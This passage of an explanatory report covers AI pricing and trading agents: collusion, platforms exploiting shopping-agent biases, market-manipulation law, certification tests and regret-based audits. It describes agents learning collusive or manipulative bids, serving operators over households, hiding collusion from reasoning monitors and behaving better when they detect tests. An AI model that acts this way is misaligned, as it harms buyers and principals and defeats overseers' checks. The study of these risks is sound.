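A buyer's agent can protect its principal from one overpriced seller by buying from another, but not when every seller charges the same high price. In the simulated neighborhood described earlier, the buyers' agents loyally accepted 18 cents per kWh because the utility charged 20. A new seller would help more than either the warning or the damages, since adding one that priced at random had a stronger effect in Garra's experiments.

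A household that sells electricity has the opposite interest. Its agent can offer the household's 8 kWh as usual and collect whatever the larger sellers' collusion adds to the price. The household may earn more per battery than the colluders, who must hold back energy to keep the price up.

An aggregator with thousands of batteries is large enough to help keep prices high. If its agent learns that holding back energy in the evening raises the price, and that rivals respond by doing the same, the agent is as loyal to its customers as the cartel member described earlier, and other people bear the loss.

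Some of the people who pay the higher prices may be the agent's own customers. Suppose a household sells 240 kWh a month and buys 300, and collusion raises both prices by 10 cents per kWh. The household earns $24 more on its sales but pays $30 more for its purchases, so it loses $6 a month. An operator paid a share of sales would still earn more.

### Platforms, sellers and biased shopping agents

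*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) describes another problem that shopping agents can face. A platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the same weaknesses in shoppers' agents, whereas ordinary tacit collusion involves rivals raising prices together. One such weakness is that language models tend to favor products near the top of a list. In one test Affonso cites, Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half 77% of the time.

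Affonso simulated a platform, six sellers and a shopping agent. The agent scored each product on its quality and price, then added a bonus for a high position, a badge such as "Best Seller", or persuasive wording. The platform learned by trial and error how much weight to give sellers' payments in its ranking. Sellers learned how much to pay and how persuasive to make their product descriptions.

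| Who learned to exploit the agent | Change in shoppers' gain (quality minus price) |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | −37.1% |

Sellers' persuasion helped shoppers when the platform ranked by quality, because sellers of better products earned higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions. When the platform sold its top positions, poor products could reach the positions where persuasion worked best. The sellers' behavior became harmful only when payments entirely replaced quality in the ranking.

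This is a serious problem for buyers, but it is not tacit collusion as defined here. The platform gains from selling positions whatever the sellers do, so nobody gives up a short-term profit or fears punishment. The size of the effect is uncertain because the shopping agent was a formula with fixed biases, not a language model.

The bias toward high positions is simpler to remedy than collusion. An operator could remove much of it by showing its agent the products in several random orders, though an operator paid by the platform has less reason to do so. When the bias was switched off and only the sellers' persuasion was left, shoppers ended up 10.3% better off than in a fair market.

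### When rivals share software

In most of these experiments, each seller has its own agent, but real competitors may buy the same pricing software. A vendor that sets both prices can keep them high without threats. In the two-seller model, a vendor that maximizes its customers' combined profit will recommend $5.50 to both.

A vendor could reach that price without intending to, depending on how it runs its tests. If one seller alone raises its price from $4 to $4.50, its profit falls from $18 to $17.50, so it returns to $4. If the vendor tries the increase on both sellers at once, each earns $19.25. The second test appears to show that buyers will tolerate higher prices, but they had no cheaper seller to switch to.

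*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested two competing agents that shared one set of strategic instructions. Another language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions after studying both agents' results. Total profit did not change significantly, but prices became steadier and each agent's profit moved closer to its monopoly level. The rewritten instructions also worked in markets the model had not used to write them. They advised agents to keep stable price differences and avoid ties, although Tian had forbidden the model to use the instructions to pass secrets.

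The best-known legal case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords. The US Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024, alleging that the software used competing landlords' confidential data to align their rents. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents, and to train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases, and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

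Keppo and colleagues see their experiment on unequal data as support for the reasoning behind the RealPage case, since prices rose only 7% when one agent could not see its rival's prices. But the comparison is loose because their agents saw public prices and ran separately, while RealPage combined confidential data from many landlords in one product. Restricting that data also does not stop landlords' software from responding to rents that anyone can look up.

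States have also passed laws aimed at shared software. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bars landlords from setting rents with software that performs a "coordinating function" among them. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers other products. It prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. Neither law clearly applies to rivals whose separate agents learn to keep prices high.

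Shared agents can also push prices down at a seller's expense. Francesco Decarolis, Maris Goldmanis and Antonio Penta (2020) analyzed marketing agencies that bid for several competing advertisers. Suppose a second-price auction sells one click, and three advertisers value it at $5, $4 and $1. If they bid separately, the winner pays $4. If one agency bids for the top two, it can withdraw the $4 bid, and the winner pays $1.

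The platform loses $3, and the second advertiser loses nothing, since it would not have won the click. But the agency has used one customer's bid to benefit another, and it could do the same when their valuations are closer. If both value the click at $5, the agency has to decide which one gets it for $1.

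## Who answers when an agent's bids mislead the market

A single agent can mislead a market, whereas tacit collusion takes at least two sellers. Market manipulation means bids or trades meant to mislead a market or distort its prices. Some manipulators lie, as Ketchup Caddy did when it registered businesses without their knowledge. Others use bids that contain no false statement, and a learning agent could stumble on the same bids by trial and error.

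### What the law prohibits

The US Congress gave FERC broad power over manipulation in 2005, after the energy company Enron had gamed California's electricity market. The rule that followed, 18 C.F.R. § 1c.2, comes from FERC's *Prohibition of Energy Market Manipulation* (2006). To prove a violation, FERC must show three things:

1. Someone used a fraudulent scheme, made a false statement that mattered, left out something that FERC's or the market's rules required them to disclose, or acted in a way that worked as a fraud.
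2. They did so with "scienter", the legal term for a guilty state of mind.
3. The conduct was connected with buying, selling or transmitting electricity under FERC's authority.

FERC modeled its rule against market manipulation on the one against securities fraud, so *Intent to Manipulate Energy Markets* (2023) advises energy lawyers to look in securities cases for examples of scienter, the state of mind the rule requires. An intent to deceive is enough. Recklessness can be enough too, although appeals courts differ on how to define it, according to the law firm Post & Schell (2015). A common test is whether the danger of misleading others was so obvious that the defendant must have known about it.

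American futures law has a narrower ban on spoofing, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. To win a conviction, the prosecutor must prove that the trader already meant to cancel the order when placing it, and recklessness is not enough.

Europe's wholesale energy rules, known as REMIT, depend much less on anyone's state of mind. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024), which revised them, treats a bid as manipulative if it "gives, or is likely to give" misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A bid that holds a price at an artificial level also counts, unless the trader can show that they had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. But for false news, the regulator must show that the person who spread it knew or should have known it was false.

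### JPMorgan's power plants

In 2013 a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay $410 million over bids that the market's software treated as cheap but that proved very expensive. It admitted the facts in FERC's settlement order but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. It controlled old gas plants in California that usually cost more to run than the market price of about $30 to $35 per MWh.

California's grid operator, CAISO, guarantees that plants it selects a day ahead will recover at least what they bid. If a plant bids $50 per MWh and the market price is $30, CAISO adds a "make-whole payment" of $20 per MWh. Each bid has one price for the lowest output the plant can run at and other prices for output above that. CAISO let plants bid up to twice their estimated cost for the minimum output.

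Suppose a plant must produce at least 100 MWh, at a cost of $45 per MWh, and could produce 200 MWh more. The market price is $30 per MWh.

1. The plant asks $90 per MWh for its minimum output, or $9,000. For the other 200 MWh, it offers to pay CAISO $30 each to take them, or $6,000.
2. The whole offer therefore costs $3,000 for 300 MWh, or $10 per MWh. This looks cheap, so the software accepts it.
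3. On the day itself, the plant asks slightly more than the market price to produce the extra 200 MWh. The software turns the plant down to its minimum, and the plant buys back those 200 MWh for about what it sold them for.
4. The plant sells its remaining 100 MWh for $3,000. They cost $4,500 to produce, so it loses $1,500.
5. CAISO owes the plant a make-whole payment. An ordinary top-up would be $6,000, to bring its $3,000 of revenue up to its $9,000 bid. But CAISO's formula paid plants in this position their full bid on top of their revenue, so the plant receives $9,000 and makes a profit of $7,500.

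The real figures follow the same pattern. On 22 September 2010, one plant earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run, a loss of $34,605. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned this into a profit of $125,382. Staff forecast that the strategy could earn $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018 if it worked at each of the company's California plants.

FERC's investigators counted 12 such strategies, ten of which the company began during the investigation. In one, it offered power cheaply late in the evening and then asked $999 per MWh for the two hours after midnight. The plants could not shut down instantly, so CAISO had to pay $999 per MWh for their output as they ramped down, when the market price was about $12.

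JD Supra's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices* notes that the company's bids appeared consistent with CAISO's rules and that the payment formulas were entirely objective. FERC answered that conduct can deceive without a false statement, and that no list of prohibited tricks could be complete. It considered the bids fraudulent because they "falsely appeared economic" to the software, while the company expected them to lose money at market prices. Evans's *Regulating Electricity-Market Manipulation* argues that FERC's rule covers only fraud, and that FERC has to stretch the rule's wording to reach other kinds of manipulation.

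FERC's case relied heavily on what the company knew. CAISO sent the company daily reports on which bids had won and at what price. Company staff gave executives a presentation that listed the make-whole payments separately from market revenue. When CAISO's market monitor asked why the company bid as it did, staff did not mention those payments.

### A decoy written into software

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, made $1.4 million in about ten weeks in 2011 with two programs he had commissioned. The appeal court's opinion, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), explains the method with an example. A trader wants to buy corn at $3.00 a bushel when the price is $3.05. He places a small order to buy at $3.00, then large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders think there is a glut, and the price falls. He buys at $3.00 and cancels the large orders within milliseconds.

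Prosecutors had to prove that Coscia meant to cancel the large orders when he placed them. Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs canceled the large orders after a short time (usually milliseconds), as soon as another trader began to fill them, or once the small order had gone through. Coscia said "That's just how it was programmed" when officials asked him why only the large orders had such a safeguard.

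Coscia's trading record supported Park's testimony. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. Coscia argued that anyone could have traded on his large orders while they were open, and some people did. The court said that a trader may lawfully place an order intending to cancel it only if some later event occurs, but Coscia had never wanted his large orders filled. He was sentenced to three years in prison, and the court upheld his conviction.

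The Seventh Circuit later confirmed that spoofing is fraud, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*. The law firm suggests defendants could still argue that spoofing deprives victims only of information about supply and demand.

### When nobody asked for the pattern

Coscia told a programmer what he wanted. The operator of a learning agent may have told it only to earn money, which suggests an argument that nobody is liable for its bids:

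- Liability for manipulation requires intent or recklessness.
- A learning agent can find a manipulative pattern that nobody asked for.
- The principal never saw the bids.
- Therefore neither the operator nor the principal had a guilty state of mind, and the law does not recognize one in software.

Liability does not always require a guilty state of mind, even in the United States. The JPMorgan subsidiary told the grid operator MISO that a Michigan plant had to run for at least 20 hours at a time, when the true figure was four. That broke a specific market rule, regardless of why the subsidiary did it. A market operator can also take back money without accusing anyone. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) reports that CAISO found a flaw in its make-whole formula, recalculated past payments, and expected to recover $52 million. If a learning agent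 had collected some of that money innocently, its operator would still have had to return it.

European regulators can go further because REMIT can prohibit a bid based on its effect, but this can also catch honest traders. Suppose a battery operator's agent offers 50 MWh, then withdraws half because its customers' batteries hold less charge than it estimated. The offer gave a misleading signal about supply, although nobody planned it. If a bid produces an artificial price, the trader can escape liability by giving legitimate reasons for the bid, but the operator of an opaque agent may not know those reasons. Saying that the agent was maximizing profit would be a weak defense, since JPMorgan's bids were also meant to maximize profit.

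A learning agent would very plausibly find a manipulative pattern by itself. FERC found that JPMorgan tested its strategies and watched how the market software responded, which is also how a learning program works. An agent rewarded for its total receipts, including make-whole payments, would have no reason to prefer market income over those payments.

But an operator that reads its accounts cannot stay ignorant for long. Suppose an agent loses $7,600 at market prices in its first month and receives $34,600 in make-whole payments, the same proportions as two of JPMorgan's plants over several months. An operator that sees these figures and leaves the agent running would have trouble claiming it did not know. If the operator never looked, a court might call that reckless, depending on how it defines recklessness.

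Spoofing is harder to prove if an agent learns that canceling large orders is profitable, without any written instruction like the ones in Coscia's programs. Its trading record would show the same lopsided cancellations, but prosecutors would have to argue that an operator who saw that record and kept the agent running meant to cancel each new order.

Not having seen the bids may protect the principal, but it does not protect the operator, which has the records. Companies also answer for what their employees do at work. The JPMorgan subsidiary, for example, paid for bids that a small unit in Houston had devised. This kind of liability works well if an employee knew what the agent was doing. If nobody knew, the court has no employee's intent to attribute to the company, so the intent-based bans leave a gap.

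### A duty to supervise

Europe has partly closed that gap by making companies supervise their trading software. Since May 2024, REMIT has had rules for algorithmic trading, in which a program sets details such as the price or timing of orders with little or no human involvement. An aggregator whose agent bids in a European wholesale market would normally count as doing algorithmic trading.

Such a company must test and monitor its software, set trading limits, and have effective controls to keep the software within REMIT and the exchange's rules. It must notify its national regulator and ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. The national regulator can ask for a description of its trading strategies, limits and tests, and the company must keep records for five years. A regulator can enforce these duties without showing that anyone meant to deceive the market or even that a bid misled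 anyone.

Regulators hold the trader responsible. After studying algorithmic energy trading, the Dutch regulator ACM stressed that traders must ensure their algorithms comply with REMIT and document how. ACER's *Revised REMIT brings new obligations* (2024) says the notifications will strengthen oversight and help manage the risks of advanced trading methods. The power exchange Nord Pool gave its members similar guidance in its *Market Surveillance Newsletter December 2024*.

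The duty to supervise still leaves some cases uncovered, because a company could run sensible tests, miss a harmful pattern and reasonably say that its controls were suitable. The penalties are also less certain than those for manipulation. Each EU country must allow fines of at least 15% of a company's annual turnover for manipulation, but the regulation requires only that penalties for breaching the algorithm rules be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The European Commission must report by May 2027 on whether countries apply the penalties consistently.

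People chose the conduct at issue in both the Voltus settlement of 2025 and the American Efficient order of 2026, so neither case shows how FERC would treat a learning agent.

### What can happen to the customer

A household that knew nothing about misleading bids is unlikely to be fined under FERC's rule, because FERC would have to prove that the household itself acted with intent or recklessness. But FERC can penalize a customer that takes part. Troutman Energy Report notes that FERC penalized Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a customer in New England's demand-response program, for "phantom load reductions".

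The Maine paper mill also knew it was inflating its baseline. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), the consultant Richard Silkman told the mill that the extra electricity would cost about $120,000, and that the mill could earn this back within a week of joining the program. A household that knowingly wastes electricity while the grid operator measures its baseline would be taking part in the same way.

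In Europe, who answers for misleading bids depends largely on whose name the trades are in. REMIT's duties fall on "market participants", meaning anyone who places orders or makes other transactions in a wholesale energy market. An aggregator that trades in its own name is a market participant, but a household that only lets the aggregator use its battery normally is not.

A small firm that uses a vendor's software to trade under its own name could be liable for manipulation under REMIT, even if it never sees a bid. If its turnover is €1 million, the maximum fine could be €150,000 to €200,000, depending on the country. REMIT also gives the firm some protection from its vendor. If the firm's pending orders are likely to move prices, they count as inside information, which the vendor may not use for its own trades.

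A household is more likely to lose payments than to be fined. Under New England's program, the grid operator dealt only with the company that had enrolled a customer, and that company was responsible for passing payments on to the customer or collecting money from it. The energy company Constellation enrolled the Maine mill and kept 10% of the revenue, while the mill received 85% and Silkman's firm 5%.

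Suppose the grid operator paid $100 on such terms and later demanded it back. The enrolling company would owe the full $100, even though it had kept only $10. Its contracts with the customer and the consultant would determine whether it could recover the other $90 from them. A household should therefore check whether its operator can take back old credits, including when the operator caused the problem.

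A household can also lose access to the market through no fault of its own. In 2013, FERC suspended the JPMorgan subsidiary's right to sell at market prices for six months because the subsidiary had broken a separate rule on market conduct. If a regulator suspended an aggregator, its customers' batteries might earn much less until the customers could join another aggregator.

### Certifying agents before they trade

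In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) propose that language models that write out their reasoning before they act should have to pass a test before they can trade, because investigators may never find evidence of intent afterwards. Their evidence concerns collusion, not misleading bids, but it is relevant to how courts could prove what an agent or its operator intended.

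They had two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices against each other for 300 rounds, and repeated the game 20 times. As in Keppo and colleagues' two-seller game, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. The table shows the average price under each set of instructions, and how much of a monopoly's extra profit the agents captured.

| Instructions | Average price | Share of monopoly's extra profit |
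|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | $1.67 | 44% |
| Maximize profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 1% |

Agents told to avoid collusion charged buyers more and earned less. This looks more like bad pricing than successful collusion, as Riemer and colleagues partly acknowledge. They found that similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4, a more capable model. The results are good evidence that a well-meaning prompt does not guarantee good behavior, though they only weakly support the claim that reasoning agents are bound to collude. An operator could show a court that it had told its agent to compete fairly, even though its customers' counterparties paid higher prices than before.

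The agents' written reasoning was no more reliable. Riemer and colleagues adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it compete or collude, and this moved its share of the extra profit a monopoly would earn from 1% to 78%. Another copy of the model read the reasoning and put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. A panel of seven models also failed to detect the change.

Such direct tampering may make a model's words a less reliable guide to its behavior than ordinary training does. When the researchers openly told agents to collude, the agents' reasoning did change noticeably. An incriminating passage could therefore be useful evidence against an operator, but an operator should not be cleared just because the reasoning looks innocent.

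Riemer and colleagues would instead judge agents by the prices and profits they produce. Examiners would keep the tests off the public internet, change them often, and include both colluding and competing opponents. A certificate would cover one fixed set of instructions and lapse if the operator changed them or retrained the model. The company would have to show that its agent was safe, so regulators would not need to prove intent.

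One objection is that simple pricing games tell us little about real markets. Riemer and colleagues reply that real markets often have stable competitors and predictable demand, which make collusion easier. Another objection is that regulators could monitor agents after release and punish violations. They reply that this works only if violations leave evidence. This argument applies better to tacit collusion than to bidding like JPMorgan's, which left a clear record of losses and make-whole payments.

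Agents might also detect when they are being tested and behave better during the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Riemer and colleagues suggest examining a model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a test, since its written reasoning may not show this.

*The Market Is the Reward* (2026) accepts that certification can help, but argues that an agent's behavior also depends on the market's rules and the other traders. In its simulation, the same agents gained or lost depending on the rule. JPMorgan's bids support this, because they were profitable only under particular payment formulas. An examiner who tested an agent in a market without make-whole payments would not learn whether it would exploit them. An agent would therefore need a new test whenever it entered a different market or the payment rules changed.

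## How bids can be audited by someone other than the customer

Unlike a certifier, an auditor who reviews an agent's actual trades does not have to predict how the agent will behave in a new market. The auditor can also use records that the household never receives, and each kind of record reveals different failures.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | Written rules that favor the operator or mislead the market | What a trained model will do in a new situation |
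| Bid log | Suspicious patterns, such as large orders that the agent almost always cancels | Whether anyone paid the operator for a choice |
| Market prices | Sales reported at false prices, and what other bids would have earned | What the agent could have known beforehand |
| Meter readings | Sales or demand cuts that never happened | Whether the sale was worth making |
| Payments | Money that the operator kept or took from a third party | Whether better bids would have brought in more |

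The simplest check is to compare what the market paid for a household's energy with what the household received. If the market paid $72 and the household received $60, the auditor can check whether the contract allows the $12 difference. A rebate from an outside buyer appears only in the operator's accounts, so the auditor needs those too. With meter readings, the auditor can also detect a claimed demand cut that never happened, and see whether a customer's use rose only on the days that set the customer's baseline. But an agent can pass both checks and still sell at a poor price every evening.

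*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing an agent using the data it logs while it trades. The agent's code may seem the most direct evidence of how it bids, but the paper argues that reviewing code requires expensive experts, may leak trade secrets, and reveals little if the program is a neural network. An examiner can also run the program on invented inputs, but can try only a few of the situations it will meet.

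Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, suggest an audit method between reading code and reading data. The auditor freezes a pricing program, tests how it responds to different prices, and maps which prices lead to which. In simulated learning programs, collusive profits were strongly correlated with two features of this map: how many prices led directly to the point where the program settled, and how many routes passed through a single point. The method needs the operator's cooperation, and the map goes out of date when the program learns something new.

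### Regret and calibrated regret

Hartline and colleagues' audit measures regret, which is how much more a trader could have earned by choosing differently under the same market conditions.

Suppose an agent has one kWh to sell each evening and may ask 20, 30 or 40 cents. It receives its asking price if the market price is at least that high, and otherwise sells nothing. On five of ten evenings, the market price is 45 cents and the agent asks 30. On the other five, the market price is 25 cents and it asks 20.

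| Asks | Five evenings at 45 cents | Five evenings at 25 cents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Always 20 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Always 30 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Always 40 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 40 whenever the agent asked 30 | 200 | 100 | 300 |

Best-in-hindsight regret compares the agent's earnings with what the best fixed ask would have earned. The agent earned 250 cents, and no fixed ask would have earned more than 200, so it passes this test.

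Calibrated regret, also known as swap regret, is stricter. For each price the agent asked, the auditor finds the best replacement, counting only the evenings when the agent asked that price. Replacing 30 with 40 would have added 50 cents, and no replacement for 20 would have helped, so the calibrated regret is 50 cents over ten evenings, or 5 cents an evening. The agent's different prices on the two kinds of evening show that it could tell them apart, but it did not make full use of that information.

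In general, let *p*ₜ be the price the agent chose in round *t*, and let *u*ₜ(*p*) be the profit that a price *p* would have earned in that round. Let σ be a rule that replaces each price with another or leaves it alone. Over *T* rounds, the calibrated regret is

*R* = max over σ of (1/*T*) × Σ [*u*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)].

The profit *u*ₜ(*p*) is (*p* − *c*) × *x*ₜ(*p*), where *c* is the unit cost and *x*ₜ(*p*) is the amount sold at price *p*. In the example, *c* is zero.

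A seller in a tacit cartel has high calibrated regret because it keeps passing up a profitable price cut. The audit ignores the price war that might follow a cut, because the threat of that war holds the cartel together. Sellers can still respond to the same news and pass the audit. For example, two hotels in a business district can both charge more on weekdays, as long as each one's weekday price is its best response to the other's.

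Hartline and colleagues show why the weaker test, best-in-hindsight regret, is not enough. In their example, buyers value each of two products at anything up to $1, and the competitive prices are about 50 and 55 cents. One seller can recognize buyers who value both products at less than 50 cents. It charges them 30 cents and everyone else 66 cents, which is also its rival's price. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it would have earned more by charging 60 cents whenever it charged 66, and calibrated regret measures that missed gain.

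Even without private information, sellers can pass the weaker test while charging more than the competitive price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which one seller manipulates a rival that uses a common type of learning program. Both sellers charge more than the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds, both profit, and neither has best-in-hindsight regret. They could not both have low calibrated regret at such prices. A seller with low calibrated regret can still be manipulated by a rival, so the auditor has to test every seller in the market.

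The same idea can also work inside the agent. Hartline and colleagues describe a proposal by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner to require a "pricing wrapper", a second program that runs around the pricing agent and keeps its regret low. The wrapper would follow the agent's advice as long as it was profitable. In the ten-evening example, it would eventually learn to ask 40 whenever the agent proposed 30. An auditor would then only have to check that the operator had left the wrapper switched on. It is still unclear how quickly a wrapper would learn in a real market.

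### Estimating what other prices would have earned

A seller's sales records do not show how much it would have sold at a different price. To estimate this, the 2024 audit requires the seller to set its prices partly at random and to log the probability of each price, the price it picked, and the amount it sold.

Suppose an agent asks 40 cents on a random 5% of evenings. The auditor counts each sale at 40 cents as 20 sales, because 1/0.05 = 20, and counts zero for every evening with a different ask. Over 1,000 evenings, the agent asks 40 cents about 50 times. If it sells on 25 of them, the auditor estimates that asking 40 cents every evening would have produced 25 × 20 = 500 sales, which is a sale on half of the evenings.

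This method works only if the agent tries each price occasionally, which costs money. If the agent in the ten-evening example chose among its three asks at random on 15% of evenings, the household would lose about 1 cent an evening. A seller may also have good reasons never to try some prices.

The 2025 version drops the requirement but counts any uncertainty against the seller. Buyers never buy more at a higher price, so sales at an untried price cannot exceed sales at the next lower price the seller tried. The auditor assumes the two are equal and calculates the highest regret that fits the data, called "pessimistic" regret. If the agent in the example never varied its asks and the auditor could not see the market price, the auditor would have to assume that 40 cents would have sold every evening, which would raise the estimate from 5 cents an evening to 15. To show that its regret was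 lower, the agent would have to ask 40 cents on some of the cheap evenings and fail to sell.

Both versions need a great deal of data. The auditor picks a target regret *r*, and wants sellers below *r* to pass and sellers above 2*r* to fail. With *k* possible prices, a highest price *P*, a smallest probability π for any price the seller uses, and an error rate α, the following number of rounds is enough:

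*T* = 2 × ln(2*k*²/α) × (*kP*/*r*)² × (1/π + 1)².

The auditor must set the target at 2.5 cents to fail an agent whose regret is 5 cents. With three asks of up to 40 cents, a 5% chance of each and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 12 million rounds. That would take nearly 33,000 years at one round per evening, or more than a century at one every five minutes. The formula covers the worst case, so a typical case might need far fewer rounds. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and consider the audit best suited to online markets with frequent sales.

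Bids are much easier to audit when a household sells a few kWh at a published price. Its ask is too small to move the market, so an auditor can use each evening's price to work out what any other ask would have earned. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that when the results of alternative bids are known, an analyst can calculate regret exactly instead of estimating it.

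Even an exact regret figure can reflect bad luck. If an agent asked 30 cents on only one evening, and the price was 45, its regret for that ask is 10 cents even if 30 was a sensible choice. The auditor needs data from enough evenings at each ask for good and bad luck to balance out.

### How the wrong seller can pass

The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost, so a seller passes if its regret is low for any cost the auditor finds plausible. A seller with high prices can exploit this. Suppose a seller's true cost is 10 cents. It charges 40 cents and sells half the time, but would always sell at 30. It earns 15 cents a round on average instead of 20, so its regret is 5 cents. If the auditor finds a cost of 20 cents plausible, both prices appear to earn 10 cents a round, so the seller appears to have no regret and passes.

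A seller may pass an audit without lying about its costs if the auditor does not know them. In simulations by Hartline, Wang and Zhang, two Q-learning programs that used their true costs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. An auditor with a regret threshold of 0.006 would have caught the seller if the auditor knew the true cost, but passed it if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible. The remedy is to investigate what costs are reasonable in that industry, or to require vendors of pricing software to log the cost each customer enters.

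The audit also covers only one run of the algorithm. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that flips a coin to choose between a colluding program and a competing one. If the coin picks the competing program, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. They defend this result by arguing that an auditor cannot tell from one run's data what the program would have done in another. A clean audit this year is therefore limited evidence of how the algorithm will behave next year, especially if the operator updates its software.

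A seller can also pass by ignoring what it knows. An agent that asked 20 cents on all ten evenings would earn 200 cents, the same as if it had always asked 40. Its calibrated regret is zero, so it passes, while the agent that earned 250 cents fails. This may be acceptable for detecting collusion, because the agent that always asks 20 isn't keeping prices high, but it is a serious defect for a household choosing an agent.

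### From collusion to loyalty

Hartline and colleagues built their audit to detect collusion among sellers. Their experiments provide no direct evidence of how well it would test whether an agent is loyal to its principal.

Above all, the extension needs a statement of what the principal wants. A seller presumably wants a profit, but a household may also care about backup power and wear on its battery. Suppose the household in the example would rather keep its kWh for an outage than sell it for less than 35 cents. Then every sale the agent made was a mistake. Asking 40 instead of 30 would have left the household 10 cents better off on five evenings, and not selling would have left it 15 cents better off on the other five. The same bids now have a calibrated regret of 12.5 cents an evening instead of 5.

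The household has to record these wishes before trading begins. Most people cannot price a kWh of backup power, but they can ask an operator to keep the battery at least half full. The auditor can then compare the agent's bids only with others that would have met that limit. Because the instruction is on record, the auditor also has no reason to give the operator the benefit of the doubt that sellers get about their costs.

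The auditor must also compare plans for the whole evening. Regret in these audits is calculated as if each choice affected only its own round, but an agent that sells a battery's charge at six o'clock has nothing left to sell at eight. If the auditor checked each hour separately, it might count the same kWh as a missed sale at both times.

High regret alone doesn't show whether an agent is careless or disloyal. An incompetent seller would also fail the audit proposed by Hartline and colleagues, who accept this because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain.

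An auditor can tell carelessness from disloyalty by calculating regret twice, once using the household's earnings and once using the operator's. If the operator could sell to one buyer for 30 cents per kWh, or to another for 28 cents plus a side payment of 1 cent to itself, an agent that always chose the second buyer would have a regret of 2 cents per kWh for the household and none for the operator. An agent that chose between the buyers at random would have regret by both measures. Consistently low regret for the operator and high regret for the household would be good evidence that the agent serves the operator. The auditor can calculate the operator's regret only if it knows about all the operator's side payments.

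### Reference agents and best-execution reports

To catch an agent that ignores useful information, an auditor can replay the same evenings with a reference agent, a competent program that has the same forecasts and instructions. Suppose the reference agent asks 40 cents when its forecast is high and 20 when it is low, and the forecast is wrong on one expensive evening and one cheap one. It earns 260 cents. By this standard, the agent that earned 250 did nearly as well as could be expected, and the one that always asked 20 fell 60 cents short. This reverses their ranking under calibrated regret.

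Comparing a trading agent's results with a reference agent's is fair only if the reference agent uses information that was available at the time of each bid, and nothing later. Someone also has to choose the reference agent before the trading period, because with hindsight it is easy to find a program that would have done better. Replaying the market with different bids is least reliable for large aggregators, because rivals might have responded to those bids.

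A simpler model is the best-execution report, which compares the prices a stockbroker obtained for its customers with a benchmark. The choice of benchmark matters, because Robinhood's prices would often have looked good against the public quote but poor against other brokers' prices. An average across all orders would also have partly hidden the losses on larger orders.

A similar report for home batteries could compare what each operator earned per kWh with the market price at the time and with other operators' results. It would need to compare similar households and should list older and newer contracts separately. Such a report costs much less than a replay.

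### Screens for rigged bids

Governments that buy through auctions often publish every bid, which has let economists develop statistical screens for collusion. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) found that losing bids in Japanese auctions were rarely close to the winning bid. If a firm keeps winning contracts at 90 million yen while its nearest rival bids 95 million, it could have bid 94 million and still won. A competitive firm would notice and raise its price, but a cartel's chosen winner may have no need to, because its rivals deliberately bid high to let it win. Like regret, this screen compares a firm's actual bids with others it could have made. In extreme cases, the pattern is inconsistent with competition whatever one assumes the firms knew.

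Another screen uses auctions in which every bid exceeds the government's secret maximum price, so the firms have to bid again. If the two lowest bids were almost equal, either firm should have roughly an even chance of being lowest the second time. Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, report that the original lowest bidder stayed lowest more than 95% of the time, however close the first round was. The second and third bidders swapped places about half the time, as they would if they were bidding only for show.

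A third screen compares firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. In a competitive auction, chance decides such close contests, so the two groups should be alike. In school milk auctions around Cincinnati in the 1980s, where dairies had agreed to let each other keep their existing customers, narrow winners were far more likely than narrow losers to be the current supplier. Elsewhere in Ohio, the two groups differed little. This strongly supports the screen, because it flagged the known cartel and not the other auctions.

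These screens are harder to use in court. Chassang and Kawai note that suspicious bids alone often aren't grounds for legal action, and that most usable evidence on American cartels comes from members who confess in return for leniency.

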